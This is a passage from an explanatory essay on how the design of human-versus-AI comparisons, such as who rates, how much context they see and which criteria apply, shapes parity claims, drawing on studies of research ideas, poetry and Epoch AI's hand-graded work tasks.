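Translation raters judged finished work but saw too little of it. Raters of research ideas have a different problem, because they judge a plan whose quality depends on what happens when someone carries it out.

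Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the study of research proposals whose novelty ratings Gupta and Pruthi later questioned. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 49 researchers in language technology each wrote one idea, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas on the same topics and picked the best with an automatic ranking. Another 79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing the source. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference was not significant.

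The comparison already favoured the machine in one respect, since each person submitted one idea and the system chose among thousands.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out the ideas and randomly assigned each expert one written by either a person or the model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper about the results, which other experts reviewed blind. Between proposal and paper, scores for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, which reversed the order and put the human ideas ahead.

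The ideas were the same, but the reviewers now knew how each method performed when somebody built it, and a proposal that sounds fresh and plausible can turn out to be a small variation that hardly works. Random assignment keeps differences in the experts' skill from biasing the comparison, but there were only 43 projects and only one expert attempted each idea, so a good idea carried out badly would have looked like a bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old, so we can learn more from the result about judging ideas by their proposals than about the ideas of current models.

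The lesson for other fields depends on whether the work is finished when the rater sees it. A poem is complete on the page, but business plans, chemical syntheses and bridge designs still have to be carried out, so blind ratings of them measure how promising they look to experts.

### Poems and their readers

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, in which readers tended to think that the poems they liked were written by humans. Their conclusion is the title of their 2024 paper, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*.

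The researchers chose ten well-known poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for poems in the style of each. They kept the first five poems it wrote for each poet, without selecting the best ones. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, in random order, and said which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In another experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on qualities such as rhythm, beauty and overall quality. The AI poems scored higher on most of them, including overall quality.

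Porter and Machery offered an explanation that limits the claim in their title. Most of their participants rarely read poetry. The imitations were simple and their meaning was plain, while the real poems were harder to follow, and participants may have mistaken that difficulty for a machine's incoherence. If so, they rated the poems by Eliot and Plath lower for qualities that the poets' admirers value.

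The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued against the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Davis and the two researchers partly address different questions. The experiment shows what a large group of people who seldom read poems prefer, and no critic's opinion of the poems can overturn that. But "rated more favorably" sounds like a judgment of the poems' quality unless the report says who the raters were, and people who seldom read poems were the wrong raters to support that judgment.

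There is little evidence from better-qualified readers. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content, and only one concerned poetry. Its two expert poets both identified the AI poem. Two people tossing coins would both be right a quarter of the time, so the result could reflect expertise or luck.

The review also shows that people's ability to recognise AI-generated text depends on who they are and what they are reading. Seventeen readers for a medical school could tell who had written applicants' personal statements only 56% of the time. Two people who assessed applicants to a physiotherapy programme recognised the AI-generated statements 97% and 99% of the time. Ramos concludes that people in general can't reliably tell. That is a fair description of the average, but a team that used it to assume its own raters were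 blind to authorship could be badly wrong.

### Benchmarks and hand grading

The same sensitivity to design appears in ratings of ordinary professional work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly level on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on standard benchmarks. Epoch also gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, and that no model met the standard on any task.

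The models look equal on the index, but they are 17 points apart on Epoch's work. The benchmarks in such an index mostly have answers a program can check, while many of the failures in the research tasks were of a different kind. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered.

The finding here also depended on the choice of human standard. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but fell short of what Epoch wants from its own staff. A company that usually hires contractors for such work could reasonably report parity on that task, and Epoch could reasonably deny it.

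People who grade work for their own organisation know what it needs, so they can catch problems that a stranger would miss. But they may also mark down a sensible answer because a colleague would have done it differently. A model grader would not be neutral either, since Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

### The limits of a parity claim

In each of these cases, researchers changed one part of a comparison and the verdict moved. A parity claim is therefore limited to the particular works, makers, raters, amount of context, criteria and date behind it:

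| Limit | A change that moved a verdict | What the invented study covers |
|---|---|---|
| These works | Dropping the sentences that were already translations | 30 stories from 30 prompts, against 30 commissioned ones |
| These makers | Hiring a second translation agency | One model at its default settings, and 30 freelance writers |
| These raters | Using professional translators instead of bilingual researchers | Five people, who disagree about which source is better |
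| This amount of context | Showing whole articles instead of single sentences | Complete stories of up to 1,000 words |
| These criteria | Reviewing the experiment instead of the proposal | Originality, as the raters understand it |
| This date | Repeating the translation competition a few years later | The version of the model that wrote the stories |

Adding prompts, freelancers and raters makes it safer to generalize to similar stories, writers and readers, and the earlier formula shows how many are needed. Larger samples don't make it safer to generalize to other contexts or criteria. A thousand more raters scoring 1,000-word stories for originality won't reveal whether the model can write a coherent novel or whether it keeps writing the same kind of story.

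A finding that a model falls short of human work can become outdated within months, when the next version appears. A finding of parity can become outdated too, because people's work and judgments also change. Translators now correct machine output, freelancers may draft with a chatbot, and readers who have seen a lot of generated prose may tire of it sooner.

A stricter design does not always restore the human lead, though researchers who distrust a parity claim sometimes write as if it would. It did for one system in 2018. Since then, professional annotators who saw whole documents have often confirmed the machine's lead, which on Czech to German and English to Serbian was larger than any Microsoft claimed. Trained writers came to prefer the machine's excerpts after fine-tuning, and the AI audiologist stayed ahead whichever rater the researchers left out. A skeptic who tightens the design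 has to accept the result either way, and it helps to say beforehand which changes would make the test fairer and why. Otherwise a critic can keep adding requirements until the humans win, just as a company can keep simplifying the test until the humans no longer win.

Changing one part of the design at a time makes it easier to tell why a result changed. If a critic of the invented study replaced the five raters with editors, swapped the freelancers for prize-winning authors and asked about style instead of originality, a new gap of 0.8 could have come from any of those changes. The critic could instead keep the 60 stories and the question, and give them to ten editors and ten regular readers. If only the editors saw a difference, the original claim would have to be limited to regular readers.

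An abstract can state most of a finding's limits and still be readable. Suppose a larger version of the invented study established equivalence within its margin of 0.3 points. Its abstract could say: "In late 2026, regular readers of short fiction rated this model's first attempts at stories of up to 1,000 words about as original as stories by freelance writers (within 0.3 points on a five-point scale)." Readers could then see that the result doesn't cover novels, famous authors or next year's model.
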